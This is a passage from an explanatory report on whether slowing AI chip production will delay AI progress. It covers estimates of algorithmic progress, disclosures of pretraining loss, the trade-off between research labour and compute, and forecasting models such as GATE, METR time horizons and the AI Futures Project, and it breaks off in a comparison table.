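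The packaging shortage was temporary, and the memory shortage probably is too, although relief could take several years. But once AI's share of wafers stops rising, building more factories doesn't restore that source of growth. To return to threefold annual growth, with better chips still contributing a factor of 1.4, manufacturers would have to more than double their advanced capacity every year. With about 425 EUV machines in place at the end of 2027, they would need another 485 in 2028 alone, about four times as many as ASML hopes to make.

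It is therefore reasonable to expect growth of about 1.7 in the late 2020s, once AI has taken most of the capacity it can get from other products. Growth could later exceed that rate. Forethought's *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* estimates that chip production could grow about 100,000-fold on the energy available on Earth, which would take 63 years at 20% a year. How quickly growth could recover after 2030 depends largely on whether ASML, TSMC and the memory makers order their next factories before they are sure of demand.

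## Whether better software can make up for slower compute growth

If growth in compute falls from a factor of 3.0 a year to 1.7, software would have to improve an extra 1.76-fold each year (3.0 / 1.7) to make up the difference. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), an economic model of AI research, pools earlier estimates of algorithmic progress into a figure of 3.22-fold a year, with an interval from 1.54 to 6.75. At the central estimate, software progress would have to rise to 5.7-fold a year, which is 2.5 doublings a year instead of 1.7, or about 50% faster. If software progress stayed at 3.22-fold, effective compute would grow 5.5-fold a year instead of 9.7-fold, and gains that used to take a year would take sixteen months.

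### Measuring algorithmic progress

Researchers measure algorithmic progress by comparing how much training compute it takes to reach a fixed capability at different dates. Suppose training a model to reach some test score took 10²⁵ FLOP in January 2024 and 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP a year later. Algorithmic efficiency then improved 3.3-fold in that year.

Such clean comparisons are rare. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) puts many models on one capability scale to find those that matched earlier models with less compute. It also estimates how fast capability rose for a fixed amount of training compute. These estimates range from 0.1 to 1.6 units of its scale a year.

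Broader reviews disagree almost as much. *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives a gain of roughly two- to sixfold a year. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) uses threefold in its calculation but mentions a newer estimate of about sixfold, and *The Closing Window* (2026) cites published figures from threefold to sixtyfold. About threefold a year is the safest central value for a forecast, but twofold or sixfold would not be surprising.

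Some of this progress may itself come from growing compute. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) adds up the compute saved by individual innovations relative to the LSTM, an older type of language model. The total saving depends strongly on the size of the training run. Developers who scale up can therefore record algorithmic progress even when nobody invents anything, because their existing methods save more at the new size.

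Suppose a method's saving doubles with every tenfold rise in training compute. If compute grew 4.1-fold a year, the historical rate that the paper cites for notable models, the saving would grow about 1.5-fold a year from scale alone. If compute grew only 1.7-fold a year, the saving would grow about 1.2-fold. Part of the measured 3.22-fold yearly gain would therefore shrink if compute growth slowed. The paper suggests that this part could be large, but the paper's total is extrapolated from experiments and published estimates, so the size of this part is uncertain.

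### Why GPT-4-class output got cheaper

The highest estimates are that the price of output as good as GPT-4's fell a thousandfold in two years, or 32-fold a year. Most of that fall didn't come from better software, so it doesn't show that software progress makes chips almost irrelevant.

*The Price of Progress* (2025) separates the causes of falling prices in 2024 and 2025. It starts with open models, whose sellers compete hard and so have little margin to cut, and then divides out the fall in hardware prices, using Rahman's figure of 30% a year. The remaining fall is about threefold a year, which the paper attributes to algorithms. It also compares closed models with open ones to estimate the effect of shrinking margins, and finds that it was smaller than that of algorithms.

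At those rates, over two years, better algorithms make output nine times cheaper and better hardware makes it 1.7 times cheaper, for a combined factor of 15. Even if falling margins had contributed as much as algorithms, the total would be about 140, well short of a thousand. The rest probably comes from the choice of models, since the thousandfold figure is based on comparing an unusually expensive model with the cheapest later one that matches it on some test. The cheaper model may be worse at everything else.

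*Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (2026) tracks prices by market tier and finds much slower declines. Prices halved every 1.10 years for economy models and every 1.55 years for mid-tier ones, less than a twofold fall per year for both. The models within each tier also improved, so these figures understate the fall in the price of a fixed capability. The paper dates a break to May 2024, when competition, especially a price war started by DeepSeek, replaced technology as the main cause of faster price cuts. As with Nvidia's margin, competition can lower prices this way only once.

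### OpenAI's pretraining record

In November 2026, OpenAI published pretraining losses, which developers usually keep secret, providing new evidence on the pace of progress. Pretraining loss, or log-perplexity, measures how badly a model predicts text after pretraining, the main stage of its training. It is the average negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to each token that actually came next. *Perplexity and Intelligence* puts GPT-3.5 at about 0.99, GPT-4 at about 0.91, and the model that began producing major mathematical results at about 0.76. With natural logarithms, those losses mean that the models typically gave the right token a probability of 37%, 40% and 47%, respectively.

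Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) analysed pretraining loss for METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*. (Ajeya Cotra also wrote the 2020 forecast.) The data cover 13 models since GPT-3.5, all tested on the same held-out part of OpenAI's own code. Loss fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, about seven times as fast. Standard scaling laws, which relate loss to compute, would have suggested a slowdown. METR's estimate of the speed-up ranges from four to ten times, depending on how the trend is fitted, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026).

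OpenAI attributes the acceleration mostly to long-term research and investment in compute, and less to automation, although AI has made meaningful contributions to the design of its latest models. The forum post *gw's Shortform* (gw, 2026) suggests a similar, mundane explanation. OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for about two years, and its president described the model that arrived around the break as two years of research coming to fruition at once. On this view, OpenAI fixed its problems, applied a backlog of ideas and used the compute it had accumulated.

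The backlog explanation fits the earlier part of the record. thezvi's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* points out that loss barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later. The "sevenfold" figure therefore compares a period of catching up with one of little progress. From GPT-4 in early 2023 to the 0.76 model in the second half of 2026, loss fell by an average of about 0.04 a year, which is twice the old trend and a quarter of the new one.

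The measurements may also be wrong. OpenAI changed its tokenizer, the software that cuts text into tokens, between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and it isn't clear that the figures correct for this. The philosopher Toby Ord worries that the curve's shape is an artefact, and the test set is small. thezvi doubts that an artefact explains the break, and Microsoft has since tested one of its own models on the same data with the same tokenizer and got 0.819. That result makes the scale more credible, but one data point can't establish a trend.

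Anthropic published its own loss curve on 4 December. Its loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, but the change is less clear than in OpenAI's curve, partly because Anthropic's had never gone flat. The two companies use different data, so their loss levels aren't directly comparable. The break in OpenAI's curve may therefore reflect the company's own history more than a change across the industry.

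Loss is also only part of capability. Two indices that combine many tests, one from Epoch AI and one from METR, show no matching break in 2026. Researchers at METR suggest that models also differ in how well they use additional output, such as long reasoning, and that progress there can raise test scores with little change in loss. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, similarly notes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that loss doesn't depend at all on reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and learns from its successes. IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议* gives Kaplan's figures for OpenAI's models. GPT-4o and the reasoning model o3 have almost the same loss, 0.904 and 0.902, but score 127 and 149 on Anthropic's version of the Epoch AI index. GPT-4.5 has a lower loss, 0.876, but scores 137, below o3.

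A plot of loss against release date can't separate the effect of better methods from that of more compute. If OpenAI's explanation is right, the 2026 acceleration came partly from the same compute growth that may slow. Another of Kaplan's disclosures is more direct evidence of software's contribution. Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026 took less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train, and many took far less. The largest training runs had probably passed that level by early 2026. Anthropic still stayed near the front, though figures for a model's training compute normally leave out the experiments that led to it.

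### Research labour and experimental compute

Slower chip growth could hurt software progress by limiting those experiments. If AI supplies far more research labour while the number of chips grows slowly, software progress will depend on how well labour can replace experiments.

Economists describe this with the elasticity of substitution, σ, the same quantity that appeared in the formula for derived demand. It is the percentage rise in the amount of compute used per unit of labour when labour becomes one percent more expensive relative to compute. A standard formula for research output R, with equal weights on compute C and labour L, is

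R = (½C^ρ + ½L^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = 1 − 1/σ

At σ = 1 the formula becomes the square root of C × L. The table starts from one unit of each, holds compute fixed and multiplies labour.

| Elasticity of substitution (σ) | Output with 4 times the labour | With 100 times | With 10,000 times |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.6 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| 1 | 2.0 | 10 | 100 |
| 2 | 2.3 | 30 | 2,550 |

When σ is below 1, compute and labour are complements, so a fixed supply of chips limits output however much labour is added. At σ = 0.5, extra labour can at most double output. Once labour is abundant in this case, research grows only as fast as compute does. When σ is above 1, compute and labour are substitutes, and adding AI researchers could keep raising output on the same chips. At four times the labour, though, the three cases are hard to tell apart.

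Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to estimate σ from the behaviour of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. They fitted two models to the data. Compute and labour were substitutes in the first model but complements in the second, which allows for the growing size of state-of-the-art AI models.

The same history can support either a high or a low elasticity of substitution (σ) between compute and researchers, depending on whether compute is measured directly or by the number of experiments it can run. Suppose compute becomes four times cheaper relative to salaries, and a company responds by giving each researcher sixteen times as much. That looks like strong substitution, with σ equal to 2. But suppose an experiment on a leading model now takes sixteen times as much compute as before. Each researcher can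 still run the same number of these experiments, even though each one costs four times as much relative to salaries. The number of experiments per researcher hasn't changed despite a large change in their price, so σ is zero.

Which model is right depends on whether useful experiments have to get larger as the leading AI models do. The data are too limited to settle this. They cover four companies over eleven years, which gives at most 44 yearly observations, and two of the companies didn't exist for most of that period. The data also end before AI agents did much research.

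*Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) lists 36 pretraining innovations used in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, two well-documented models, and estimates how much compute each took to develop. Half would have been possible even if researchers had been limited to eight H100s, or to the total computation used to train GPT-2, a 2019 model. This is good evidence that some useful ideas don't need very large experiments. But that half may not account for half of the gains, and an idea developed with little compute may still need a large run to show that it works at scale.

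Barnett also found that, among innovations that needed significant compute, the amount required doubled every year. If research compute triples each year, a company can run 50% more such projects than the year before, but if it grows only 1.7-fold, the company can run 15% fewer. The expected slowdown in chips would therefore cause this compute-heavy research to shrink, unless researchers learned to waste less compute.

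### Getting more from each experiment

AI could save compute by choosing better experiments. If an AI system got the same results from half the experimental compute, the saving would offset a little over a year of the slowdown in compute growth from 3.0x to 1.7x a year. Such savings are limited because the useful experiments would still have to run. If 80% of experimental compute goes to ideas that fail, skipping them all would reduce compute use by a factor of five, offsetting a little under three years of the slowdown. Further savings would have to come from making the useful experiments smaller.

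According to *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), a news report, OpenAI researchers said in company interviews that they were still better than AI at picking promising research directions, and people had supplied most of the key ideas behind the newest models. One pretraining specialist was not at all sure that this advantage would last.

A survey in OpenAI's *Research acceleration* suggests roughly how much compute AI labour can replace. The median researcher said they would give up 30% of their team's compute to keep coding agents for three months. If a team is equally productive with agents and 70% of its compute as with all of its compute and no agents, then having agents is equivalent to having 1.43 times the compute. That would offset seven or eight months of the slowdown in compute growth. These are opinions about a short period,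 and researchers who had worked with 30% less compute for years might answer differently.

In the NanoGPT speedrun, volunteers compete to train a small model to a fixed standard as quickly as possible on fixed hardware, so the gains come from software. According to The Decoder's article on a new cost measure from METR, 82 improvements since May 2024 have made training 33 times faster, or nearly six times faster each year over about two years. But each test takes only minutes, and techniques that work on a small model may not carry over to large ones.

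METR used the speedrun to compare the full cost of human and AI research, including salaries, experiments and running the AI. Human research cost about $2,500 for each 1% of extra speed, and contributors spent most of their time on ideas that failed. Six AI models each got up to $10,000 to improve on an already highly tuned record. The best two gained about 1% and 1.5%, and the best model was cheaper than people only for budgets up to $3,300. The models had to find improvements that experts had missed, which is close to what real research involves. The Decoder points out that newer models may do better.

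METR's investigation of Anthropic found capabilities advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with an interval of 1.3 to 3 times. thezvi reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that METR attributes most of the acceleration to AI doing research. METR saw no bottleneck that would stop a further speed-up, but Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks, which is the part most relevant here.

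A new training method may instead explain why Anthropic's models seem to have begun improving about twice as fast in late 2025. The blogger nostalgebraist, in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a page of comments started in 2024, observes that OpenAI's models sped up by a similar amount in 2024, when the company introduced reasoning models. Each company sped up once, so Anthropic may have benefited from large-scale reinforcement learning later than OpenAI did. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of acceleration in three of four measures and also credits reasoning models. If nostalgebraist is right, the doubling is little evidence of AI's value as a researcher.

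Even if METR is right about a doubling, we can't tell from it how well labour replaces compute. METR (2026) cites estimates by staff that AI makes them two to four times as productive, but warns strongly about how far to trust these estimates. In the table above, four times the labour on the same chips raises output by a factor of 1.6, 2.0 or 2.3, depending on how well labour replaces compute, and all three factors lie inside METR's interval.

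### A full offset or a second slowdown

To fully offset slower compute growth, software would have to improve about 50% faster than before. A lasting doubling of its rate of improvement would be more than enough. Software progress might even speed itself up, because more efficient software lets a company run more AI researchers on the same chips, and those researchers improve the software further. But good ideas also get harder to find. Economists compare these two effects using r, the number of times software efficiency doubles when research input doubles. If r is above 1 and AI does all the research, progress accelerates. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) cites estimates of r between 1.2 and 1.9 for three fields of AI research, but calls the evidence on compute bottlenecks mixed.

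*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) lists ways this loop could fail. AI researchers need chips to run on, their ideas need chips for testing, and the next model needs chips for training. A company whose chip supply is barely growing has to take chips from one of these uses to give more to another. The median researcher's use of OpenAI's agents already costs $2,400 a day at list prices, so abundant AI labour would itself require substantial compute.

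The same estimates of r roughly indicate how severe the slowdown could be. If labour is already abundant and σ is below 1, research input grows only as fast as compute, 1.7-fold a year. Software growth then settles at 1.7^r-fold a year, between 1.9- and 2.7-fold, compared with 3.22-fold in the past. Combined with the growth in compute, this makes effective compute grow between 3.2- and 4.7-fold a year, and AI advances at half to two-thirds of its old pace. This assumes that estimates of r from past data still hold when compute is the scarce input.

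Better choice of experiments and cheaper research labour could bring large gains that companies have only begun to realise, even if compute and labour are complements. For a few years, these gains could plausibly make up for a chip slowdown that starts around 2028. Software could keep compensating into the 2030s if small experiments remain a reliable guide to large models. Otherwise, each further gain would have to wait for more chips.

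## What forecasting models conclude about dates

Forecasting a date requires both growth rates for chips and software and a target, meaning how much additional effective compute some kind of AI requires. The models below use very different targets, so their dates can differ even where their growth rates are similar.

### From growth rates to years

If effective compute grows by a factor of g each year, it grows by a factor of g^T in T years. To find how long it takes to grow by a factor of F, set g^T equal to F and take logarithms of both sides:

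T = ln F / ln g

The table applies this to a target 1,000 times today's level. Threefold compute growth slows to a rate of 1.68 once AI's share of advanced wafers stops rising.

| Growth in physical compute | Growth from software | Combined growth (g) | Years to gain 1,000-fold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 9 | 3.1 |
| 1.68 | 3 | 5.04 | 4.3 |
| 1.68 | 2 | 3.36 | 5.7 |
| 1.68 | none | 1.68 | 13.3 |

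Slower chip growth by itself adds a little over a year. If software growth also falls from 3 to 2, the total delay is about two and a half years. The last row assumes that software stops improving, which is unlikely, but it shows how inaccurate a forecast could be if it counted only chips.

If software progress holds steady at a factor of 3 per year, a fall in annual compute growth from a factor of 3 to 1.68 increases the time needed to reach any given combined gain by 36%. The delay is four or five months for a tenfold gain and more than two years for a millionfold gain.

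These cases also assume that the slowdown starts today. If it starts in two years, effective compute will already have grown 81-fold, with about a 12-fold increase still needed. That increase takes 1.6 years with the slowdown instead of 1.1, so the delay shrinks to about five months.

Nobody knows F for any of the disputed achievements. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) names two main uncertainties: how to measure algorithmic progress, and how effective compute translates into the share of real tasks that AI can do. A 1,000-fold error in F moves the forecast date by 3.1 years at the fastest rate in the table and by 4.3 years at the next fastest. Both shifts are larger than the delay from slower chips.

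### Ten conditions for 2043

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders (2023) reached one of the most pessimistic conclusions in *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely*. They wrote it for an Open Philanthropy contest whose judges put the chance of artificial general intelligence (AGI) by 2043 between about 10% and 45%. Ted Sanders had studied semiconductor physics and worked at OpenAI, and Ari Allyn-Feuer ran AI products at the drug company GSK.

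The AI they are forecasting must be quick and affordable to train for nearly all economically and strategically valuable tasks, do them at human cost or less, and be in use at scale by 2043. This excludes superhuman AI that is too expensive and cheap AI with large gaps in its abilities. They list ten conditions and estimate the probability of each, assuming the earlier ones are met.

| Condition | Probability |
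|---|---|
| Someone invents the necessary algorithms | 60% |
| AI can learn faster than people do | 40% |
| Running AI costs less than $25 an hour per human equivalent | 16% |
| Companies invent good, cheap robots and build them at scale | 60% |
| Production of chips and power grows enough | 46% |
| Regulation does not derail progress | 70% |
| AI itself does not cause a delay | 90% |
| War does not derail progress | 70% |
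| Pandemics do not derail progress | 90% |
| A severe depression does not derail progress | 95% |
| All ten | 0.4% |

The cost condition is the least likely, and it depends most directly on chips. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders estimate that a human brain does 10²⁰ to 10²¹ operations a second. An H100 does about 10¹⁵, so matching a brain would take between 100,000 and a million of them. At the spot price of $1.90 an hour quoted earlier, renting them would cost $190,000 to $1.9 million an hour, or 7,600 to 76,000 times the limit. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders expect hardware to improve by no more than about 100-fold in 15 years. To meet the condition, AI would therefore also have to use much less computation than a brain.

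A hundredfold gain in 15 years is 36% a year, which is close to the long-run trend in price-performance. The hardware assumption has therefore held up well so far.

The comparison with the brain looks much weaker. The 70-billion-parameter model in the earlier example needs 140 billion operations per token. At 100 tokens a second, it does 1.4 × 10¹³ operations a second, about seven million times fewer than the low estimate for a brain. The leading models are probably larger, but they would have to be millions of times larger to match that estimate. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders gave an 80% chance that AGI would need between 10,000 times less and 10,000 times more computation than a brain. Today's models can do a lot of paid programming and office work with far less computation than the bottom of that range. But they fall short of doing nearly all valuable work, so they don't settle how much computation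 AGI would need.

Chip production has also grown. The essay treats a need for 100,000 wafers as easy to meet and a need for a billion as nearly impossible. A gigawatt of Rubin chips takes 55,000 wafers, so 100,000 wafers would supply less than two gigawatts, and Dylan Patel expects America alone to add about 20 gigawatts in 2026. A billion wafers would supply about 18,000 gigawatts, which is still out of reach.

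The usual objection to this method is that a long enough list of conditions makes anything look unlikely. If ten conditions each have an 80% chance of being met, the chance that all of them are met is 11%, and even at 90% each it is only 35%. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders accept that multiplying ten probabilities almost always gives a low number, but they argue that the result is still right if every condition is necessary and every estimate takes the earlier conditions into account.

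That second requirement is hard to meet. Suppose there is an even chance that AGI needs little computation. If it does, the cost condition and the production condition each have a 90% chance of being met, and otherwise each has a 10% chance. Each condition then has a 50% chance overall, and multiplying the two gives 25%. The true chance of both is 41%, because both depend on the same unknown fact. A forecaster who underestimates this dependence at several steps gets a total that is far too low. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders say they allowed for it. For example, they assume that a world on its way to AGI builds factories and power plants much faster than today's world. They also assume that such a world faces a higher risk of war and regulation, which lowers the total.

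The essay's conclusion holds under fairly large changes to its technical estimates. Raising the probability of each of the first three conditions to 90% brings the total only to 7.6%, because the outcome still depends on robots, factories and avoiding all five kinds of derailment. The essay is therefore mostly an argument about replacing nearly all human work, including physical work. AI that does most remote work needs no robots, so it could arrive long before 2043 without contradicting the 0.4% estimate.

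### A limit on spending around 2029

Vladimir Nesov, who writes about AI scaling, published a forecast in 2025 that rests directly on the spending premise. He compared the systems used for developers' largest training runs. OpenAI trained GPT-4 in 2022 on about 24,000 chips. Its site in Abilene, Texas, was due to have 400,000 to 500,000 Blackwell chips in 2026, with about 160 times the computing power of the GPT-4 system, or growth of 3.55-fold a year.

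The cost of such a system was growing 2.35-fold a year, from $4–5 billion in 2024 to $22–28 billion in 2026. On that trend it would reach $140 billion in 2028, which Nesov considered borderline plausible, and $770 billion in 2030. He thought the cost probably couldn't get that high unless AI had become much more capable by then.

Nesov assumed that price-performance would keep improving 1.4-fold a year after spending stopped growing. Training compute would have grown about 2,000-fold between 2022 and 2028, and the timing formula shows how long another 2,000-fold would take:

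ln 2,000 / ln 1.4 = 22.6 years

That puts it at about 2050. He also expected the later growth to achieve less, because developers would be short of text. He estimated that a model that made the best use of a $140 billion system would need about 1,400 trillion tokens, several times more than the raw web archives contain.

One reader challenged the growth rate by starting from chip production instead of budgets. The reader expected compute to grow 1.56-fold a year, combining 1.3-fold growth from making more chips with 1.2-fold from making better ones. Nesov then reconsidered his assumption of flat budgets. The largest investment projects of the dot-com boom cost $19–26 billion in today's money, and 25 years later the biggest cloud companies could afford about $80 billion a year. If similar growth in investment raised AI budgets 1.1-fold a year, compute would grow about 1.54-fold a year, close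 to the reader's figure. The second 2,000-fold gain would then come in about 2045.

Lower chip prices would have a limited effect. Nesov calculated that removing the chip designer's profit could cut the cost of a whole training system by at most about 60%, a one-time saving of 2.8 years. Another reader thought even a 1.4-fold yearly improvement in price-performance was too optimistic, because chip sales pay for the research that improves chips. If sales stopped growing, price-performance might nearly stop improving. Nesov replied that the surge in AI spending hadn't yet had time to affect chip technology, so it wasn't clear that the link was so strong.

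The forecast applies only if training models to reason fails to keep producing new abilities and nothing else makes AI transformative first. Nesov said he didn't particularly expect this condition to hold. The forecast is also based only on physical compute, which would take about seventeen years to grow 2,000-fold at 1.55-fold a year. If software also kept tripling efficiency each year, effective compute would grow that much in about five years.

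Revenue has since grown, which would help lift the limit. Nesov assumed that a mildly useful product for everyone in the world might earn roughly $100 billion a year. OpenAI and Anthropic's combined revenue passed that rate in 2026. By the earlier payback arithmetic, $40 billion of chips needs about $29 billion of yearly AI sales, so a $140 billion system needs about $100 billion and a $770 billion system about $560 billion.

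Anthropic's third-quarter revenue was equivalent to $68 billion a year. If it doubled every year, it would reach about $540 billion in late 2029. A $140 billion system in 2028 therefore looks affordable, although the company also has to pay for its other chips. The $770 billion system would need three more years of doubling, which is possible but far from assured.

### When the budget depends on the returns

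Nesov chose the level at which spending stops, whereas *GATE* (2025), Epoch AI's model of AI and the world economy, calculates the level of spending. An imaginary planner divides the whole economy's output between consumption, ordinary capital, chips, and research into hardware and software to make people's consumption over time as valuable as possible. Increasing effective compute allows AI to do more tasks, which raises output, and the planner can put some of the extra output back into compute.

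Research spending R improves hardware efficiency H, the computing power that a dollar buys, at a yearly rate of

growth of H = θ × H^(−φ) × R^λ

Here θ sets how productive research is, φ is positive if ideas get harder to find, and λ sets how much extra spending helps. Software follows the same rule with its own values. *GATE* then scales each growth rate down as efficiency approaches a physical maximum. Halfway there on a log scale, research of the same quality produces half the growth. Better software improves every chip already in use, while better hardware improves only new purchases. The stock of chips loses about 30% of its computing power each year as chips fail or become obsolete.

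Expanding quickly costs extra. If x is the capacity added in a year as a fraction of the existing stock, the planner pays this multiple of the normal price:

((1 + a × x)^χ − 1) / (χ × a × x)

The constant a sets how soon the extra cost appears, and χ (chi) sets how steeply it rises. The paper considers values of χ above 2. With illustrative values of 1 for a and 2.5 for χ, adding half the existing stock in a year costs 1.4 times the normal price per unit. Adding an amount equal to the existing stock costs 1.9 times the normal price, and adding nine times the existing stock costs 14 times the normal price.

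*GATE* assumes that automation begins at one threshold of effective compute and is complete at a higher one. Between the two, every tenfold increase in effective compute automates the same share of tasks. If the upper threshold is 10,000 times the lower one, each tenfold increase automates a quarter of the tasks that people still did at the start. Within limits, developers can also make up for a smaller training run by letting the model compute for longer on each task. In the paper's example, 100 times more inference compute has the same effect as ten times more training compute.

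The post introducing Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025) reports that investment in compute may exceed 10% of world output, about 50 times its level when the post was published. In the model, most of this investment comes before AI has earned much, because the model's planner expects automation to repay it. Even with modest returns to research, the world accumulates enough effective compute to automate most tasks within two decades. While automation proceeds, the economy grows at 2 to 20 times its recent rate of about 3% a year.

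Epoch AI advises against reading these figures as precise predictions. With the default settings, the model's planner immediately devotes 20% of world output to AI, or nearly $20 trillion a year, which Epoch AI calls unrealistic. Actual AI capital spending in 2026 is about 1% of world output. In the model, investing $25 trillion at once is optimal, a result Epoch AI called dubious in a later article on lead times.

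Part of the gap arises because the planner in the basic version knows in advance that automation will be worthwhile and counts every benefit to society, while a real company is unsure of the return and keeps only what its customers pay. One optional setting adds uncertainty, and another reduces the share of research benefits that investors take into account.

*GATE*'s treatment of chip production is a more serious problem for dating a slowdown. In the model, a planner in a hurry can get the chips by paying 14 times the normal price. In 2026, TSMC could not have finished a new factory within a few months at any price. *GATE* therefore addresses a different question from Nesov's. It shows that economics does not limit spending to 1% of output, since much higher spending would be worthwhile if it led to full automation. It is much weaker evidence about how fast that spending could turn into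 computing power.

### Time horizons if compute slows

Some newer forecasts replace F with a trend in test results. METR measures an AI agent's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person takes to do the software tasks that the agent completes with a given reliability, usually 50%. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) reports a horizon of 39 minutes for OpenAI's o1 model and a past doubling time of 218 days. At that pace, the horizon would double eight times in the 4.8 years after o1's release, reaching a month of working hours in 2029. According to the paper, limits on compute are likely to slow the trend somewhat, with more investment in algorithms making up part of the difference.

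Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, estimated how large the slowdown could be. In their model, the time horizon depends on effective compute, and algorithms improve only through experiments that use compute. If developers split their compute between training and experiments in constant proportions, the growth rates obey

growth of horizon = γ × (1 + λ/β) × growth of compute

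where growth means the yearly change in the logarithm. The constant γ (gamma) is the percentage rise in horizon from 1% more effective compute. The ratio λ/β gives the growth in algorithmic efficiency for each unit of growth in experimental compute. Because both constants stay fixed, halving the growth rate of compute also halves the growth rate of the horizon.

This means software progress offsets much less of a compute slowdown than in the table at the start of this section. At OpenAI, compute and time horizons grew at nearly the same rate between 2018 and 2025. If both triple every year, eight doublings of the horizon take ln 256 / ln 3, or about 5 years. If compute growth falls to 1.68-fold a year, horizon growth falls to the same rate and the wait becomes 10.7 years. With software growth steady at 3-fold a year, the same slowdown made the wait only 36% longer.

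Whitfill and colleagues based their forecast on OpenAI's projection of its compute spending up to 2030, which The Information reported in September 2025. They assumed that computing power per dollar would keep improving at its 2018–2025 rate. In their forecast, compute stays near its old trend until about 2028 and grows more slowly after that. AI reaches 50% reliability on one-month tasks in 2033 instead of 2029, and 80% reliability seven years later than the simple trend would suggest. Harder goals are delayed longer because more of the progress towards them comes after the slowdown begins.

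The paper tests one part of the theory with two families of models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. Within each family, the algorithms stay almost the same while training compute varies, so the logarithm of the horizon should rise linearly with the logarithm of compute. A single slope for all 30 data points explains 91% of the variation that remains after allowing for differences between families and tests. Correcting for how efficiently each model used its training compute raises this to 95%.

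But the line bends slightly at the top, and Whitfill and colleagues don't consider the test decisive. If the bend is real, each further gain takes more compute than the last. Allowing for the bend increases the delay in reaching one-week tasks from two years to seven.

In a variant of the model where human researchers matter as well as experiments, halving compute growth cuts horizon growth by about 45% instead of 50%, provided the research staff keeps growing as before. This small difference reflects only human labour. The paper states that its model excludes the possibility of large numbers of AI researchers speeding up software progress on the same chips. The model's projected delays therefore apply to the case where compute and labour are strong complements.

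The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group known for its scenario *AI 2027*, notes in *AI Futures Model* (2025) that the recent doubling time has been closer to four months. At that pace, eight doublings from o1 would take under three years and end in 2027. Whitfill and colleagues expect chip growth to slow after that, so the slowdown would not delay reaching this target.

### The AI Futures Project's model

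The AI Futures Project forecasts when AI will automate AI research. Its first milestone is the Automated Coder, an AI that the leading AI company would find harder to give up for programming than all its human programmers. Its model estimates how much effective compute this milestone requires and simulates how fast the leading developer reaches it. Research speeds up as AI takes over more of the coding, but experiments still need chips. After the Automated Coder, AI also has to learn research taste, the skill of choosing which experiments to run.

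Growth in compute and human staff slows over time in this model, which the AI Futures Project gives as one reason its forecasts are more spread out at later dates. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast* adopted the main assumptions of the group's chip supply forecast, which was unpublished at the time. In *Compute Forecast*, growth in the world's AI compute falls from 3.4-fold a year in the past to about 2.2-fold today and 1.25-fold by 2031, mostly because of a shortage of lithography machines. These projections measure compute in gigawatts of capacity. If chips also do 26% to 55% more work per watt each year, the range of trends found earlier, growth in 2031 would be about 1.6- to 1.9-fold, close to the 1.68-fold used above.

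The project has estimated how much the slowdown changes its forecast. Its previous model, with median settings, predicted a slightly stronger milestone, the superhuman coder, in January 2027. The new model predicted it in December 2031. Slower growth in compute and staff accounts for about one of those five years, and treating experimental compute as an input to research accounts for about another. New settings for the time-horizon trend add one more. The remaining two years come from assuming that AI that can't yet do all the coding speeds up research less.

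The shape of the time-horizon trend affects the forecast dates more than the chip slowdown does. The project's forecasters expect each doubling of the horizon to come more easily than the last, since an AI that can do tasks of any length would have an infinite horizon. Under the settings of Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the forecasters, a steady doubling time would delay the Automated Coder by five years, to 2034.

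Forecasts have moved earlier during 2026. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) brought Kokotajlo's median for the Automated Coder forward from late 2029 to mid-2028, and his colleague Eli Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030. In a later update, the AI Futures Project added two other ways to estimate the compute requirement, one based on how much AI speeds up programmers and the other on the leading AI developer's revenue. Both gave dates similar to those from time horizons.

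The project also includes a simple version of the programming method. Kokotajlo estimates that AI makes programmers at the leading companies twice as productive, a gain of 1 if their productivity without AI is set at 1. He expects that gain to double every five months and thinks the Automated Coder corresponds to a 20-fold speed-up, or a gain of 19. Going from 1 to 19 takes 4.2 doublings, or about 21 months. Most of that time falls before chip growth is likely to slow much.

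These inputs are partly guesses. The twofold speed-up is a compromise between a study that found at most a 1.2-fold speed-up and a survey in which Anthropic's staff reported a fourfold one. If the gain takes ten months to double, the wait is three and a half years. The revenue method assumes that the leading developer's revenue is growing five- to sevenfold a year, but Anthropic's revenue grew 47% in the third quarter of 2026, which is equivalent to 4.7-fold a year. The forecasts also assume that companies move as fast as they technically can and that governments don't restrict them.

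One author's version of the model gives a 70% chance of an Automated Coder by January 2030, which the author lowers to 60% to allow for factors the model omits. Its compute projections date from December 2025, and the author now expects more spending on AI infrastructure than those projections are based on.

### Why the dates differ

| Forecast | Target | Spending | Hardware | Software | Date or delay |
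|---|---|---|---|---|---|
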